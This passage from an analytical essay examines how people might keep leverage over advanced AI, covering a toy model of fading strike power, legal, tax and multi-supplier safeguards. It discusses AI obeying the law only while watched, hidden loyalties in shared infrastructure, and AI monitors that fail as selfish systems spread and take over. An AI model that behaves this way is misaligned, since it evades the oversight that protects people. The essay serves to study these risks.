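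### A toy model of a fading lever

A simple calculation shows how early the last chance could come. All the numbers about AI in it are invented. Suppose that 80 percent of essential work needs people today, that this share halves every three years, and that a mass refusal to work has force only while the share is above 10 percent. The share falls to 40 percent after three years, 20 percent after six and 10 percent after nine, so the lever lasts nine years. In general:

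*years the lever lasts = halving time × log₂(starting share ÷ minimum share)*

If organizing a mass refusal takes five years, people would have to begin within four. At that point they would still be doing about 32 percent of essential work, more than three times the minimum, so anyone who looked only at the current share would think there was plenty of time.

Indians needed 27 years to get from the first Noncooperation campaign in 1920 to independence. At that pace, people would have had to begin 18 years ago. The table changes only the speed of automation:

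| Human share halves every | Lever lasts | Latest start if organizing takes 5 years | Latest start at India's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 6 months ago | 22.5 years ago |
| 3 years | 9 years | 4 years from now | 18 years ago |
| 6 years | 18 years | 13 years from now | 9 years ago |
| 9 years | 27 years | 22 years from now | Now |

Making strikes more effective helps less than slowing automation. If strikes still worked at 5 percent, they would remain useful for only one more halving, or three years in the original example.

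India's 27 years are a crude measure of how long organizing takes, because they include long pauses and a world war, and noncooperation didn't end British rule by itself. The model also wrongly treats all work as equally useful to withhold. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get the same help from several identical groups, they will undercut one another until none has any leverage. If only a few thousand people can repair chipmaking machines, they might have more power than millions in jobs that anyone can do. But they might use that power only for themselves.

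Mohseni's own model replaces the arbitrary 10 percent with a condition. An AI that doesn't care about people can be expected to leave them at least as well off as they were before AI only if:

*share of resources people need < share of output the AI would lose without their help + share it would lose in a conflict with them*

Suppose people need 5 percent of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 3 percent of its output without their work and another 1 percent in a conflict, they can threaten a loss of only 4 percent, which is too little to secure what they need. It would be enough if technology let people live well on 3 percent. Even then, an AI that bargained hard might give them only what it took to keep them working.

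The condition assumes that the AI wants the resources people have. If it doesn't, people could keep what they have even without leverage. Mohseni also assumes, rather than proves, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable.

### Keeping domination reversible

A side that is growing stronger can't easily commit to today's terms, because it will later have the power to break them. Mohseni therefore thinks people should try to bind AI to future terms while they can still halt its development. Some proposals would bind AI systems, and others would bind the governments and companies that use them.

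One safeguard is to keep people in the security forces. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, so that a leader planning a coup would need many people, some of whom might refuse, as in Seoul. But a country with such limits might lose to one without them. Forethought admits that some of its rules could slow the adoption of AI, and it prefers safeguards that reduce military strength only slightly. That preference may rule out the most useful safeguards, because soldiers can block an order only if the machines can't carry it out without them. Relying on soldiers in this way causes delay, which a rival would have a strong reason to remove from its own forces.

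Another proposal, made in 2025 by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders even when obeying would help the people they work for. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks this is legally feasible. Spanish law already lets people sue an investment fund that isn't a legal person, so it could place duties on an AI without giving it rights. Regulators could approve each system before its release and cut off its computing power if it repeatedly tried to break the law.

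Hernandez Delgado is much less confident about the technical side. An AI might obey the law only while it was being watched, which she calls "performative compliance." Training it to follow the letter of the law would encourage it to find loopholes, while training it to follow the spirit would require the judgments about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that existing laws may not cover actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed and scale.

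The protection that law offers against AI also depends on who makes the law. An AI that obeyed the law in British India would have enforced the Rowlatt Act and the salt tax. AI can already draft legislation and interpret contracts, according to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), so the systems that the law was supposed to restrain might help to write it. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, even a binding law only moves the problem to whoever enforces it.

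Taxes could preserve people's incomes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A 10 percent tax would add ten cents to each dollar billed, and the money would go to the country where the customer is. Cloud companies would check the token count, because AI companies would have a reason to underreport it. The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment.

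Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while they still need their citizens and so have an incentive to pass it. They consider the objections that companies could avoid the tax by running AI on their own computers, and that AI firms might move to countries with lower taxes. The United States could also threaten tariffs, as it did when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips and having groups of countries adopt the tax together.

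A more basic problem is that a government funded by token taxes would need its citizens as little as an oil state does. Irwin and colleagues make this comparison too, but they exaggerate when they say that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudi citizens are fairly comfortable but have little say in how they are governed. A token tax could produce the same result, so it would work better as a way to share wealth than as a way for citizens to keep power.

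The remaining proposal is to rely on several independent AI suppliers, so that a government or the public could replace one that misbehaved. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that alternative suppliers can stop a failure from spreading, but point out that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure. Competing AI companies often use the same chips and cloud providers, so a fault or hidden loyalty introduced there could affect all of them.

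Suppliers could also use their AI to monitor one another's. Mohseni examines whether this would prevent AI systems that share resources with people from losing out to systems that don't. Suppose the systems that share leave people 10 percent of their resources, while the others leave nothing and use the extra to spread. If monitors catch half of the offenders and take 40 percent of their resources, an offender loses 20 percent on average, which is more than the 10 percent it keeps by not sharing.

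But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, they catch a smaller share of offenders as offenders become more common. Once half of the systems are selfish, the average loss has fallen to 10 percent, no more than an offender gains. Beyond that point selfish systems take over, although nothing dramatic need happen when they become the majority. Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the AI population. These would avoid this problem, but they would still have to understand systems that might be far more capable than themselves.
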